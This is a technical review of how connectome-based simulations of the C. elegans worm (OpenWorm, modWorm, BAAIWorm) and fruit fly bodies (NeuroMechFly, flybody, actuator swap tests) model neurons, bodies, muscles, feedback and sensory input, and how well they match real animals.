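OpenWorm leaves the choice to the user. Its network generator, c302, which Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, introduced, asks for two settings: which cells to include and how much detail to give them. The cells can be all 302 neurons and the muscles, or a subset such as the 20 neurons of the pharynx. The detail comes in levels:

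- Level A uses leaky integrate-and-fire cells, and every connection waits for a spike.
- Level B adds a variable that tracks how active each cell is, and models gap junctions as electrical connections.
- Level C gives each cell ion channels, the pores that let charge through its membrane.
- Level D keeps the channels and adds the cell's branching shape.

Variants C1 and D1 replace spike-triggered synapses with ones that transmit continuously. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for the nervous system, makes C1 the default and reserves level A for testing connections.

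The equations at level C1 are more detailed, but their constants were not all measured in neurons. Every neuron has the same four channels, whose properties come from a model of worm muscle because recordings from neurons were scarce when the developers built C1. Every chemical synapse has the same strength, and every neuron is a single compartment with one voltage. OpenWorm lists all three as known approximations. About 121 classes of neuron have no direct electrical recordings to check the model against.

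In modWorm, each neuron also has a single voltage, which changes as current flows in and out:

$$C\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -G^c (V_i - E_{\text{cell}}) - \sum_j G^g_{ij}(V_i - V_j) - \sum_j G^s_{ij}\, s_j\, (V_i - E_j) + I_i$$

$V_i$ is the cell's voltage and $C$ its capacitance. The first term on the right is the leak towards the resting value $E_{\text{cell}}$. The second is current through gap junctions, which flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower. The third is current through chemical synapses, where $s_j$ measures how much transmitter neuron $j$ is releasing and $E_j$ decides whether the effect excites or inhibits. $I_i$ is any current the experimenter injects. The connectome supplies the conductances $G^g_{ij}$ and $G^s_{ij}$ through its synapse counts. Release has its own dynamics:

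$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = a_r\,\phi(V_i)\,(1 - s_i) - a_d\, s_i$$

The function $\phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with voltage, $a_r$ sets how fast release builds up and $a_d$ how fast it decays.

Kim and colleagues tried leaving out the second equation, so that release depended only on the present voltage. The simulated worm then moved forward whether they touched its head or its tail, and it moved much more slowly. The time course of a synapse, which wiring diagrams don't record, therefore helped determine the worm's direction.

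BAAIWorm has the most detailed cells of the three. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an account from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, the institute behind the model, describes neurons divided into compartments, with synapses and gap junctions placed along their branches. The team repeatedly adjusted connection weights and other parameters until the cells and network behaved like recorded ones. The institute says the model includes 302 neurons, the entire nervous system. Kim and colleagues, however, place BAAIWorm among machine-learning-assisted models that generally make compromises, such as using part of the connectome or leaving out the sense of body position.

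### Starting the movement

A network of worm neurons with no input has no reason to crawl, and in OpenWorm the developers supplied most of the reason by hand. For their demonstration of forward crawling, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues used 39 neurons: the two AVB command neurons, 18 B-type motor neurons that excite muscle and 19 D-type motor neurons that inhibit it. They then added four kinds of drive:

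- A steady current kept the AVB neurons active, in place of the neurons that normally excite them.
- Alternating pulses went straight into the first seven muscles of each row, because the model left out the neurons that control the head.
- Rhythmic pulses went into DB1 and VB1, the B-type motor neurons nearest the head, on the assumption that a pattern generator exists upstream.
- Extra excitatory links joined each B-type motor neuron to its neighbour. In a real worm, a bend in one part of the body excites motor neurons further back, and the links approximate this without using a body.

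In this setup, waves of activity travelled down the muscles from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. Gleeson and colleagues also gave all connections the same weight and assumed which ones excite and which inhibit. The result shows that such a circuit can pass a rhythm toward the tail and keep the two sides of the body alternating. It cannot show where the rhythm comes from, because the injected pulses supplied it.

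The coupled version of OpenWorm had the same gap. Its neurons started from voltages "set manually", according to *OpenWorm*, a 2018 review of the project by Sarma, Lee and other contributors to it. From these voltages, c302 calculated the muscles' calcium levels, and Sibernetic turned the calcium into contraction. The connectome could drive the body this way, but the reviewers judged the detail inadequate for biological research.

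Kim and colleagues used simpler input, injecting constant currents into neurons that biologists had already linked to touch. A computer search found the current strengths that moved the worm furthest. For forward movement, these were 0.7 nA into the PLM touch neurons of the tail and 1.3 nA into AVB. Backward movement took 2.8 nA into the ALM touch neurons nearer the head and smaller currents into the command neurons AVA, AVD and AVE. The motor neurons oscillated with a period of about 1.8 seconds going forward and 3.4 seconds going backward. Because the input was constant, that rhythm must come from the network. The direction of travel is weaker evidence about the network, since the search had selected currents that produced it.

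BAAIWorm places the worm in a simulated gradient of food concentration. The local concentration continuously affects the neurons, which drive the muscles that move the worm to a new concentration. The National Biomedical Imaging Center acknowledges that these sensory inputs are simplified. Most worm models handle one kind of stimulus at a time. In *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans*, Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues (2017) set out to model many kinds together, both those an experimenter applies and those the worm meets as it moves.

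### Letting the body act on the neurons

A worm senses its own bending, and some models depend entirely on this feedback. *Gait modulation in C. elegans*, by Boyle, Berri and Cohen, describes a model in which sensory feedback generates the undulation, and the same mechanism covers the full range from swimming in liquid to crawling on gel. Kim and colleagues point out that the model's motor neurons are simple on–off units, and that its movement becomes unstable when more realistic neurons replace them.

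In 2018, information in OpenWorm flowed only from c302 to Sibernetic, and Sarma and colleagues described a return path, from forces on the skin to sensory neurons, as under development. They wanted it for tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away when something taps its dish, because that behaviour needs a complete loop from sensation to movement. In 2021, Gleeson, Alicea and colleagues still listed sensory feedback under "ongoing and future work".

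By 2026 the plan had become more specific. OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* gives the touch response its own design document, with c302 as the foundation. Palyanov and Khayrulin cite touch as one reason to keep a three-dimensional body, since it requires measuring strain in the skin particles. But the forward-crawling circuit that DD002 presents as validated is still the one from 2018, which uses injected pulses and links between neighbouring motor neurons instead of a sense of stretch. The same document marks several of the programs for comparing the worm's movement with recordings as still to be written if they are missing.

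modWorm uses an unusual method to feed the body's bending back into the nervous system. Biologists don't have a formula that converts a bend into a voltage in each neuron, so Kim and colleagues took the formula they had for the opposite direction, from neurons to muscles, and ran it backwards.

They begin with the forces that the muscles exert at time $t$: 24 numbers for the dorsal side of the body and 24 for the ventral side. They split each number equally between left and right, which gives a list $E(t)$ of 96 muscle forces. In the forward direction, these forces come from the voltages $V(t)$ of the 279 neurons through a table of connections $M$, with a row for each muscle and a column for each neuron:

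$$E(t) = M\,V(t)$$

Going backwards means finding voltages that would produce a given set of forces. There are 279 unknown voltages and only 96 forces, so many answers fit. Kim and colleagues choose the smallest one, using a standard tool called the pseudo-inverse, $M^{+}$:

$$V_E(t) = M^{+} E(t)$$

Suppose two neurons drive one muscle equally and the muscle's force is 1. Voltages of 1 and 0 would produce this force, and so would 3 and −2. Of all such pairs, the pseudo-inverse returns the one with the smallest sum of squares, ½ and ½. The signal goes back only to neurons that drive muscles, because all other neurons always receive zero.

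The last step adds these voltages to the network after a delay $t_d$:

$$V(t) \;\rightarrow\; V(t) + \alpha\, V_E(t - t_d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the feedback. The combined voltage then replaces the ordinary one throughout the neural equations, so it affects leak, gap junctions and transmitter release. Kim and colleagues tested several delays against recordings of real worms bending, and a delay of about 0.5 seconds, roughly a quarter of the worm's forward cycle, gave the closest match.

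To simulate a touch on the tail, Kim and colleagues inject a pulse of about 3 nA into the PLM neurons. Activity spreads through the network to the motor neurons, which begin to oscillate, and the muscles produce a first wave of force. Half a second later, the model feeds that wave back to the motor neurons as added voltage, which helps produce the next wave. After the pulse fades out, the worm keeps crawling on feedback alone. A pulse into the ALM and AVM touch neurons, nearer the head, starts backward crawling in the same way. The feedback works equally well when the first wave is set off by an outside force on the body instead of a pulse into neurons.

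This feedback loop barely passes through the body, and its signal is closer to a delayed copy of the motor command than to a sense of position. Kim and colleagues assume that the surroundings push back in proportion to muscle force, so they calculate the feedback from that force and never use the body's actual shape. In these equations, holding the simulated worm straight would not change the feedback to its neurons, but it would change a real worm's stretch signal. The real signal also reaches motor neurons further back than the bend that caused it, whereas modWorm returns each force to the neurons that drive the corresponding muscle and relies on the delay to keep the wave moving.

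The models therefore differ in what fails without feedback. In the model by Boyle and colleagues, undulation itself requires feedback. The c302 circuit produces waves without a body if it is given rhythmic pulses and the artificial links between motor neurons. In modWorm, forward crawling, backward crawling and turning all work without feedback while the experimenter keeps the current on, but a movement needs feedback to continue after the touch has ended. OpenWorm could not simulate tap withdrawal while its feedback loop was open, because tap withdrawal needs real sensation.

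### Removing neurons

The strongest evidence for modWorm comes from ablation, the removal of chosen neurons. Biologists have killed neurons in real worms and recorded how the animals respond to touch. Kim and colleagues repeated 20 of these experiments in simulation, covering gentle and harsh touches at each end of the body, and the change in speed or direction matched that of the real worms in 19. As a control, they removed random pairs of neurons, which on average made no difference. They had not fitted the individual synapses to any of these results, so the agreement is some evidence about the wiring. The comparison is coarse, however, because it covers only whether a worm slowed, stopped or reversed, not the exact size of the change.

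Some effects of removing neurons were hard to guess from the wiring diagram. Removing AVD changed the response to a gentle touch near the head more than removing AVD and AVA together did. Removing AVB alone left the normal retreat intact, as did removing PVC and LUA together, but removing all three types slowed it considerably.

One simulated ablation contradicted the textbook role of AVA, which biologists class as a command neuron for backward movement. A touch on the tail should send the worm forward, but without AVA the simulated worm moved slowly, and in about half the runs it went backwards. Kim and colleagues then killed AVA in live worms with a light-activated toxin and touched their tails with a hair. These worms averaged 19 µm/s, close to the 13 µm/s of the simulated worm without AVA. The simulated control moved at 142 µm/s, and intact worms matched that speed. Of 26 live worms without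 AVA, 16 backed up spontaneously for at least a second. Other laboratories had already found signs that AVA matters for forward movement, but Kim and colleagues predicted it using a model based on the connectome.

Ablation can also show which neurons a behaviour needs. In modWorm, stimulating the RIV motor neurons for three seconds turns a forward-crawling worm by about 90 degrees. Kim and colleagues removed each pair of neurons connected to RIV in turn. Removing SMDV had the largest effect, and the worm kept crawling forward. An experiment could test this prediction in real worms.

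BAAIWorm's developers altered synaptic connections instead of removing cells, and the simulated worm's movement changed. This is a weaker test because the team had tuned those connections to produce realistic activity, so altering them could be expected to disturb the movement even if the tuned values differ from those in a real worm.

### Comparing the simulations with real worms

To measure how well modWorm's postures match those of real worms, Kim and colleagues describe each body shape as a mixture of a few standard shapes called eigenworms. They add up how much each eigenworm contributes over a run and compare the proportions with those of freely moving worms, whose own variation gives a margin of 6.7%.

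They first tried the measure with a travelling wave of force from outside. Applied directly to the body, the wave gave postures about 20% off. When they converted it into neural voltages and let the network drive the body, the error fell to 4.6% forward and 3.6% backward, for waves with a period of about two seconds. The network evidently reshapes a crude push into something more like a worm. With only a touch pulse and feedback to go on, the same model did much worse:

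| Version of modWorm | Forward error | Backward error | Direction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0% | 12.2% | yes |
| Spiking in two neuron types | 14.7% | 14.9% | yes |
| Extra inhibitory channel | 13.3% | 12.3% | yes |
| Newer connectome | 6.4% | 4.8% | yes |
| All three additions | 8.8% | 13.0% | yes |
| Newer connectome, fitted to forward crawling | 1.9% | 14.6% | forward only |
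| Simplified synapses | 11.7% | 14.3% | forward only |

The newer map improved the postures more than either addition to the cell biology. Combining all three changes gave worse postures than the newer map alone, so a builder can't assume that each realistic detail brings the model closer to the animal.

Tuning a connectome to improve one movement can disrupt another. Kim and colleagues used a search algorithm to adjust 5,146 connection strengths, each between half and one and a half times its mapped value, until forward crawling looked right. This fitted version had the lowest forward error of all, but the simulated worm lost the ability to back away from a touch. Training can even make wiring do jobs it never had. For example, researchers have driven a simulated fly body with the worm's connectome.

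The table also shows a weakness in the error measure. The version with simplified synapses cannot crawl backwards, yet its average error is nearly the same as the base model's. The measure adds up each shape's contribution over a whole run, so it ignores the order of the shapes, which differs between forward and backward crawling.

The evidence that the simulated neurons behave like real ones is weaker. In modWorm, the DB and VB motor neurons are most active in forward crawling, when activity travels from head to tail. The DA and VA motor neurons are most active in backward crawling, when activity travels from tail to head. Two patterns of activity across the network account for about 91% of the neurons' activity. Recordings from real worms broadly show all these features, but Kim and colleagues call the match qualitative, and it does not establish that any given neuron has the right voltage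 at the right moment.

OpenWorm plans a stricter test. It would calculate how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together in the model, do the same for recordings of about 189 real neurons, and correlate the two sets of results. DD002 sets a target correlation above 0.5. A correlation of exactly 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation between pairs unexplained. BAAIWorm resembles recorded activity partly because its developers adjusted the network to do so.

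### What the three worms lack

Although the worm is the nearest thing to a whole-animal simulation, all three bodies consist of little more than a wall and the muscles that bend it:

| | OpenWorm | BAAIWorm | modWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | up to 302; 39 in the crawling demonstration | 302, according to its institute | 279 |
| Body | 3D particles, with internal fluid | 3D mesh | 2D rod of 24 segments |
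| Muscles | 96 units | 96 units | 95, grouped by position |
| Surroundings | simulated fluid or gel | thrust and drag on the surface | resistance to motion |
| Input | sine waves, or current into chosen cells | food gradient | current into chosen neurons, or outside force |
| Return signal from body | planned; links between motor neurons in its place | food concentration as the worm moves | muscle force turned into voltage after 0.5 s |

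None of these bodies has a working gut, pharynx or reproductive system. Sibernetic distinguishes only muscles and treats all other tissue as bulk elastic matter or liquid. OpenWorm plans to add organ circuits and egg-laying. The 279 neurons in modWorm exclude the 20 that run the pharynx, so its boundary is at least consistent there, because both the organ and its neurons are missing. c302 can include the pharyngeal neurons, but Sibernetic has no pharynx for them to move.

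Leaving out an organ while keeping its neurons may have side effects. Kim and colleagues changed two cell types to fire spikes. One was AVL, a motor neuron that helps drive defecation. Real AVL neurons spike, so the change made the cell more realistic. But the simulated worm has no gut, and its average posture error rose from 13.1% to 14.8%, mostly because of AVL. The runs varied enough that the difference could be chance. If it is real, AVL was disturbing the muscles that remain in the model while its own target was missing.

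## Which parts of the fly's body to build, and how faithfully

A worm's body is roughly a tube, while a fly's is a hard shell with dozens of joints, six legs that can grip a ceiling, and wings that beat about 200 times a second. Few groups build a simulated fly body from scratch. Eon Systems, Minnick and colleagues, and Muñoz Arias all used an existing model, NeuroMechFly, for walking, and Muñoz Arias added a second, flybody, for flight. Anyone who uses either model also accepts its developers' decisions about what to include.

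### NeuroMechFly, a body for walking

The first version of NeuroMechFly appeared in 2022. Its developers embedded an adult female fly in resin, scanned it with X-rays and turned the scan into a three-dimensional mesh of the outer skeleton. They then cut the mesh into 65 rigid segments and connected them with hinges.

NeuroMechFly has seven degrees of freedom per leg, meaning seven angles that can change independently, and 42 across its six legs. Earlier work had listed only six per leg. When the developers replayed the filmed movements of real flies through six-angle legs, the simulated joints ended up well away from the real ones. They tried adding a seventh angle at several places, and only a roll near the joint between the leg's first two segments clearly fixed the problem.

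The exact shape of the segments matters for some behaviours. When the developers replaced the scanned legs and antennae with plain sticks and replayed a fly's grooming movements, the feet no longer touched the antennae. Wang-Chen and Ramdya suggest that cylinders may be good enough for walking, while grooming may need accurate shapes because it depends on which body parts touch.

In 2024, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues presented a second version, which runs in MuJoCo, in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*. They let the neck rotate in three directions instead of one and divided each antenna into three segments. The outermost segment, the arista, bends in a real fly, but simulating a soft part would have taken too much computation, so they mounted a rigid one on springy joints. They gave the other antennal joints all three possible rotations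 because nobody knows how many the real ones have.

The model fly also has sticky feet. Real insects have adhesive pads that can hold more than 100 times their body weight, but the physics of the pads is too complicated to simulate. Instead, an extra force presses each foot against whatever it touches while the foot is planted, and switches off while the leg swings forward. The simulated fly slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees without this force, but could sometimes climb past the vertical with it. Nobody knows how real fruit flies free their feet, so this switching is only a placeholder.

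NeuroMechFly's leg movements come from video of a real fly. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a fly walking through a narrow corridor and extracted 16 steps from 0.3 seconds of video. Nine of these ended close enough to where they began to be repeated in a loop. From these nine, they chose one step for each pair of legs, picking the combination that carried the body furthest forward with the least sideways drift. NeuroMechFly's walking controllers replay these three steps and adjust their timing and size, so the path of each leg through a step comes from the video even when a connectome supplies the controller's commands.

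By default, a controller can set the 42 leg angles and the six adhesion switches. It receives the angle, speed and force at each leg joint, the position and motion of the thorax, and the contact forces on 36 leg segments. It can also receive the light reaching 721 facets in each eye and the strength of odours at four points on the head. The body has wings, an abdomen and a proboscis, but Wang-Chen and colleagues had not implemented flight, egg-laying or feeding. They list muscles and aerodynamics among future additions.

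### flybody, a body for walking and flight

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a model body that can both walk and fly. They took a female fly apart, dissolved the soft tissue, bleached what was left and photographed it under a confocal microscope, which captures one thin layer at a time. The model has 67 segments and 66 joints, with 102 degrees of freedom. They reduced its mesh from 22.6 million points to 20,000 so that the simulation would run fast enough.

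To find the mass of each body part, the modelers weighed 52 flies in two batches, removing the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn. The simulated fly weighs 0.983 mg. Each of its parts has the right weight but no internal structure, because MuJoCo gives each part a uniform density.

The wings have torque actuators, which apply a commanded turning force. Most other joints have position actuators, which receive a target angle and supply the force needed to approach it. Position actuators make training faster, but muscles don't work this way. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against reading biological meaning into the commands and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques. This matters for anyone attaching a connectome, because a motor neuron's firing rate is not a target angle. A builder can change the actuators. *MIMIC-MJX*, a framework for training simulated animals to copy recorded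 ones, uses the same fly body for walking but drives it with 61 torque actuators.

#### Approximating the air

A flapping wing leaves swirls of air that affect the next stroke. Calculating this flow in full would take far too long, so flybody treats each wing as a thin, rigid ellipsoid and computes the force on it only from its shape and current motion, ignoring the effects of earlier strokes. Of the five physical effects it includes, drag and the lift from air circulating around the wing produce nearly all the force. The other three are 10 to 100 times weaker.

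To tune this approximation, Vaxenburg and colleagues first made the simulated wings follow a recording of a hovering fly, with an average error below 5% of the stroke. They then adjusted the lift and drag coefficients until the lift roughly balanced the fly's weight. Because they chose the coefficients to make the body hover, its ability to hover is weak evidence that the air forces are right. Flight controllers retrained with these coefficients changed by 20% still performed well, which is better evidence.

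Muñoz Arias found that flybody steadies itself too quickly in free flight. The simulated body lost half its rotation within 0.55 wingbeats, whereas a real fly takes about two. This difference changes what any controller has to do.

#### Training and scoring the controllers

flybody comes with controllers that contain no connectome. They are artificial neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out movements, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Each network receives signals from the body's sensors together with the path the fly should follow, and it sends commands to the actuators. The score depends on how closely the simulated fly matches a recorded one.

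The flight recordings were 272 trajectories lasting about 53 seconds in total, half of them mirror images of the other half. They came from *Drosophila hydei*, a larger species, because no better free-flight data existed. A fixed pattern generator supplies the wingbeat of a hovering fly, and the network learns to make small corrections to it. On 56 trajectories kept out of training, the median error was 0.25 mm in position and under 5 degrees in orientation.

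The team had far more data for walking, about 80 minutes of video from above. The video showed only the two-dimensional positions of 13 points on the body, so they estimated the height of the feet and calculated joint angles to match. They trained one network on about 13,000 clips and tested it on 3,200 others. The median error in orientation was 4 degrees. The published position error is 0.4 cm, which is longer than the simulated fly, so it is probably a misprint for 0.4 mm.

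These scores show that the body can perform the movements, given a suitable controller. They are weaker evidence that it moves as a fly does, because the networks were rewarded for copying fly movements. The simulated fly kept an average of 3.1 feet on the ground when walking at 4 cm/s and 3.9 at 1 cm/s, much like real flies, but its training had rewarded realistic leg movements.

Features that were not part of the score are more informative. The walking network learned to switch on the adhesion in its feet when a foot was planted, although it was not rewarded for doing so. The flight score did not include wing angles, but the simulated fly still turned as real flies do, through small differences between its left and right strokes. Its wingbeat frequency matched less well. Real flies changed theirs by up to 40 Hz during manoeuvres and the model by 10 Hz at most, partly because its pattern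 generator could vary the frequency only within a 10% range centred on 218 Hz.

To speed up training, the team froze the legs during flight and disabled the wings during walking, so neither controller had to control the whole body.

### What both bodies leave out

The two bodies compare as follows:

| | NeuroMechFly v2 | flybody |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the shape | X-ray scan of a female fly | microscope images of a dismantled female fly |
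| Joints | 7 angles per leg, plus neck, antennae and others | 66 joints with 102 degrees of freedom |
| Standard actuators | 42 leg joints | torque at the wings, target angles at most other joints |
| Adhesion | six feet | six feet and the mouth |
| Sensors | leg joints, body motion, contact, vision, smell | joints, balance, touch, vision |
| Air forces | none | approximate, on rigid wings |
| Demonstrated movement | walking and climbing | walking and flight |

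Both are shells of rigid parts, with no gut or other working organs, no soft tissue and no realistic muscles. Their sensors read quantities such as joint angles directly, whereas a real fly measures them with organs that have their own positions and mechanics. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that actuator strength is often a free parameter because it is hard to measure in the animal. In their view, modellers can adjust settings like the time step at will, but should not tune such physical properties, including joint stiffness and muscle properties, just to make a simulation look better.

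Muscles are the largest omission. Vaxenburg and colleagues explain that adding them would require finding every muscle and where it attaches, simulating how it wraps around the joint, and measuring how its activity turns into force. Filming the animal isn't enough for the last step, because a limb has more muscles than degrees of freedom, so many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement. For the neck and the wing hinge, they suggest "virtual muscles", which would convert muscle activity directly into torque without reproducing the anatomy.

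Work on the legs has started. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) uses Hill-type muscles, a standard model with a contracting element, a spring beside it for the muscle's passive stiffness, and a spring in line with it for the tendon. The first NeuroMechFly offered a simpler muscle model, made of a spring and a damper, which is quick to compute but less faithful to biology. Even the Hill model is an imperfect fit, because many fly muscles attach directly to the shell, often without a tendon.

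### Replacing the muscles with motors

In November 2026, Muñoz Arias tested how much the missing muscles matter by running both BANC and MaleCNS and changing the parts that turn motor neuron spikes into force. If a behaviour persists after the change, it probably depends more on the wiring than on the details of the muscles.

In Muñoz Arias's design, each joint has a standard interface called a port. Spikes enter on one side, and torque and angular velocity appear on the other. A user can replace a muscle with a motor by editing a configuration file, without changing the network. Muñoz Arias also labels every stand-in and lets the user switch it off. The stand-ins include the walking controller, a detector that reads the escape neurons, added electrical connections for the giant fibre, and flybody's trained flight network.

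Every leg actuator starts from the same rule. Each spike of a motor neuron raises an activation $a$, which then decays:

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.4\,(1 - a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{a}{12\ \text{ms}}$$

A neuron that fires steadily at 100 Hz makes $a$ swing between about 0.24 and 0.54. The activations of all the motor neurons that pull a joint in one direction, weighted by their strength, add up to a commanded torque of at most 30 µN·mm. The four actuators differ in what they do with that command:

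- The first-order actuator applies the torque directly to the joint.
- The series-elastic actuator passes it through a spring and a damper, so the force arrives slightly late and the joint has some give.
- The Hill-type pair consists of two opposing muscles that can only pull.
- The geared motor is an electric motor with a heavy rotor and a slightly springy gearbox.

The Hill-type muscles weaken as they shorten faster. Apart from a separate damping term, the fraction of its full force that a muscle keeps while shortening at speed $v$ is

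$$f(v) = \frac{1 - v/v_{\max}}{1 + v/(0.15\,v_{\max})}$$

The muscle keeps 54% of its force at a tenth of its top speed, but only 12% at half its top speed. A leg driven this way can hold a load well but has difficulty swinging quickly.

Muñoz Arias also wrote all four actuators in a form that keeps track of energy:

$$\dot{H} = P_{\text{source}} - D - \tau\omega, \qquad D \ge 0$$

An actuator's stored energy $H$ rises with the power $P_{\text{source}}$ drawn from the supply and falls with the power $D$ lost as heat and the power $\tau\omega$ (torque times angular velocity) delivered to the joint. An actuator that obeys this energy balance can't create energy, so any energy created in the simulation would come from numerical error. Energy balanced almost perfectly in the actuators. In the body it balanced to within 0.19%, provided the physics engine took steps of 0.01 ms or, for the stiffest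 motor, 0.0033 ms.

#### The push test

When something bends a fly's leg, sensory neurons in the leg excite the motor neurons that resist the bend. To measure this resistance reflex, Muñoz Arias applied a small torque to the joint between the femur and tibia, the fly's equivalent of a knee, for 200 ms. The test compares how far the joint has moved late in the push with the motors on and with them off:

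$$\text{held ratio} = \text{median over cases of } \frac{\text{movement with motors on}}{\text{movement with motors off}}$$

A ratio of 0.73 means the joint moved 27% less when the network could act on it. The eight cases covered different legs and both directions. The reflex counted as surviving if the ratio was below 0.9 and at least half the cases showed a reduction of more than 10%.

Muñoz Arias tried 20 settings on each connectome. Some varied a property such as the stiffness of the gearbox or the top speed of the muscles. Five were mixed bodies, with motors on some legs or joints and muscles on the rest. The reflex persisted in all 20 settings in MaleCNS, with ratios from 0.44 to 0.88. In BANC it was weaker and persisted in 19 of 20, with ratios from 0.70 to 0.88. The one setting that failed, with a ratio of 0.92, had motors on every femur–tibia joint and muscles everywhere else. With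 motors on all the joints the ratio was 0.72, so the mismatch between neighbouring joints probably caused the failure.

Reversing the tuning of the leg sensors made the network assist a push on the joint instead of resisting it, and in most comparisons the real wiring held the joint better than shuffled copies did. Both results count against the possibility that passive stiffness explains the resistance.

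The score of 39 out of 40 depends on which settings were included. In earlier runs, Muñoz Arias varied the damper in the series-elastic actuator more widely. MaleCNS kept the reflex with damping of 0.5 or less and lost it at 2 or more. BANC was less regular, but every setting with damping of 10 failed. With the standard spring, damping of 0.5, 2 and 10 makes the force lag behind the command by roughly 2, 7 and 33 ms. So the reflex works with very different kinds of actuator, but not if the actuator responds too slowly.

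#### Walking speed and energy

In the walking tests, NeuroMechFly's controller stood in for the leg circuits. Its target angles became torque commands, which each actuator carried out as well as it could:

| Actuator | Speed with BANC (mm/s) | Speed with MaleCNS (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Hill-type muscle pair | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Geared motor | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Faster geared motor | 10.0 | 11.9 |

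With the same connectome and controller, the choice of actuator changed walking speed by a factor of two to three. Making the motor respond faster nearly doubled the walking speed, which suggests that speed depends on how quickly the actuator responds, not on whether it is a muscle or a motor. All of these speeds are within the range of real flies, which walked at up to about 40 mm/s in the flybody recordings, so a plausible speed does not show that a simulation has the right muscles.

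The slower actuators also used less energy, doing about 44 µN·mm of work per millimetre walked, half as much as the first-order actuator. Changing the actuator did not clearly change steering in response to a moving visual pattern, although the differences between repeated runs were as large as any effect of the actuator.

#### A muscle that flight cannot do without

A fly's wings beat far faster than its flight motor neurons fire. The muscles that power the wings contract when stretched, so two opposing muscles keep triggering each other, and the neurons' spikes only supply the calcium that keeps the muscles ready to contract. None of the four leg actuators works this way, so Muñoz Arias had to build a separate flight muscle. With it, motor neuron spikes kept the simulated fly's wings beating.

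Its output was sensitive to whether the muscle's calcium had a ceiling. Without one, motor neurons firing at a constant 12 Hz made the wings produce lift almost exactly equal to the fly's weight. After Muñoz Arias added a ceiling to stop the strokes from growing too large, the same spikes produced lift of only 0.71 times the weight, too little to keep the fly in the air.

### How much body a test needs

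Muñoz Arias draws a practical rule from the leg experiments. A test of what the wiring does locally, such as whether it resists a push at a joint, can use a simple actuator. A test of gait, speed or energy needs actuators with accurate response times and energy use. The push test measures whether the network reduces a movement, and almost any prompt force in the right direction will do that. Walking speed depends on how much force the actuators deliver within each step.

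By contrast, Wang-Chen and Ramdya suggest that studies of low-level sensorimotor circuits, such as those behind reflexes, may need detailed muscles, tendons and sense organs, while studies of how an animal chooses its actions may not. Their view is compatible with the earlier one if the earlier one is about whether a reflex exists and theirs is about how it works. The held ratio in MaleCNS doubled from the best setting to the worst, so a builder who wants to know how strongly a fly resists a push still needs the right muscle.

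The experiment also varied only one part of the body. All four actuators used the same activation rule, maximum torque and borrowed assignment of motor neurons to joints, so a wrong assignment would have affected every setting equally. A simulation that works with crude muscles may also still need accurate senses. The reflex disappeared when the leg sensors had a maximum firing rate of 100 Hz instead of 200 Hz, and the 200 Hz figure was a guess.

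The simulation's parts also don't fully match. MaleCNS comes from a male, but both bodies are female. The ratio of lever arm to fibre length in the Hill-type muscles comes from stick insects, and the stiffness of the muscles' springs is also a guess. The walking tests had only three runs per actuator, with the leg's position sensors switched off, so they can't show whether the resistance reflex helps a fly to walk. Because walking and flight use different bodies, the simulated fly can signal a take-off but can't leave the ground.

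## Turning events in the simulated world into sensory firing

A physics engine can output a joint angle, a contact force or the brightness of part of a scene, but a model neuron takes spikes as input. For each sense, the builder therefore has to choose which neurons receive the signal and how fast they fire in response to a given stimulus. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists the firing rate among the unsolved problems of joining a brain model to a body, and explains that the company chose its own values by hand.

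Muñoz Arias wrote a rule for each of these senses:

| Sense | Neurons that receive the signal | What sets their firing |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | taste neurons of the mouthparts and feet | contact with food, up to 100 Hz |
| Smell | receptor neurons for smell | odour concentration at each antenna, levelling off when strong |
| Vision | neurons inside the optic lobe | output of a separate, trained model |
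| Wind and sound | neurons at the base of the antennae | rotation of a springy antenna |
| Head touch | bristle and touch neurons | contact, with a response that fades |
| Leg position | stretch receptors and hair plates | joint angle and speed, up to 200 Hz |
| Leg load | strain sensors in the shell | contact force, up to 200 Hz |
| Balance | haltere neurons | timing within each wingbeat |

Few of these numbers are firing rates measured in a fly. The smell rule takes the relative response of each type of receptor neuron from DoOR, a database of measured odour responses. The 100 Hz limit for taste matches the sugar signal that Shiu and colleagues used to calibrate their model. Muñoz Arias calls the 200 Hz limit for the legs a guess.

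### How a firing rate enters the network

The fly projects deliver a sensory signal in much the same way. To make a neuron fire at rate $r$, Muñoz Arias gives it an input event in each time step $\Delta t$ of 0.1 ms with probability $r\,\Delta t$. At 100 Hz, the chance is 1% per step. The events arrive at random but average out to the chosen rate, a pattern known as a Poisson process. Each one raises the neuron's voltage by 250 times the synaptic weight:

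$$\Delta v = 250\,W_{\text{syn}} = 250 \times 0.275\ \text{mV} = 68.75\ \text{mV}$$

A resting neuron is only 7 mV below threshold, so one event raises its voltage nearly ten times as much as needed to make it fire. A spike through a single synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 mV at its peak, so matching one event would take simultaneous spikes through roughly 1,600 synapses. Even with the lower weight that Muñoz Arias uses for MaleCNS, an event adds 45 mV.

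Driven sensory neurons also lack the 2.2 ms pause that follows a spike in other neurons, so every event becomes a spike. Minnick and colleagues keep the pause when they drive descending neurons directly. With the pause, a drive of 600 Hz produces only about 259 spikes a second (600 / (1 + 0.0022 × 600)).

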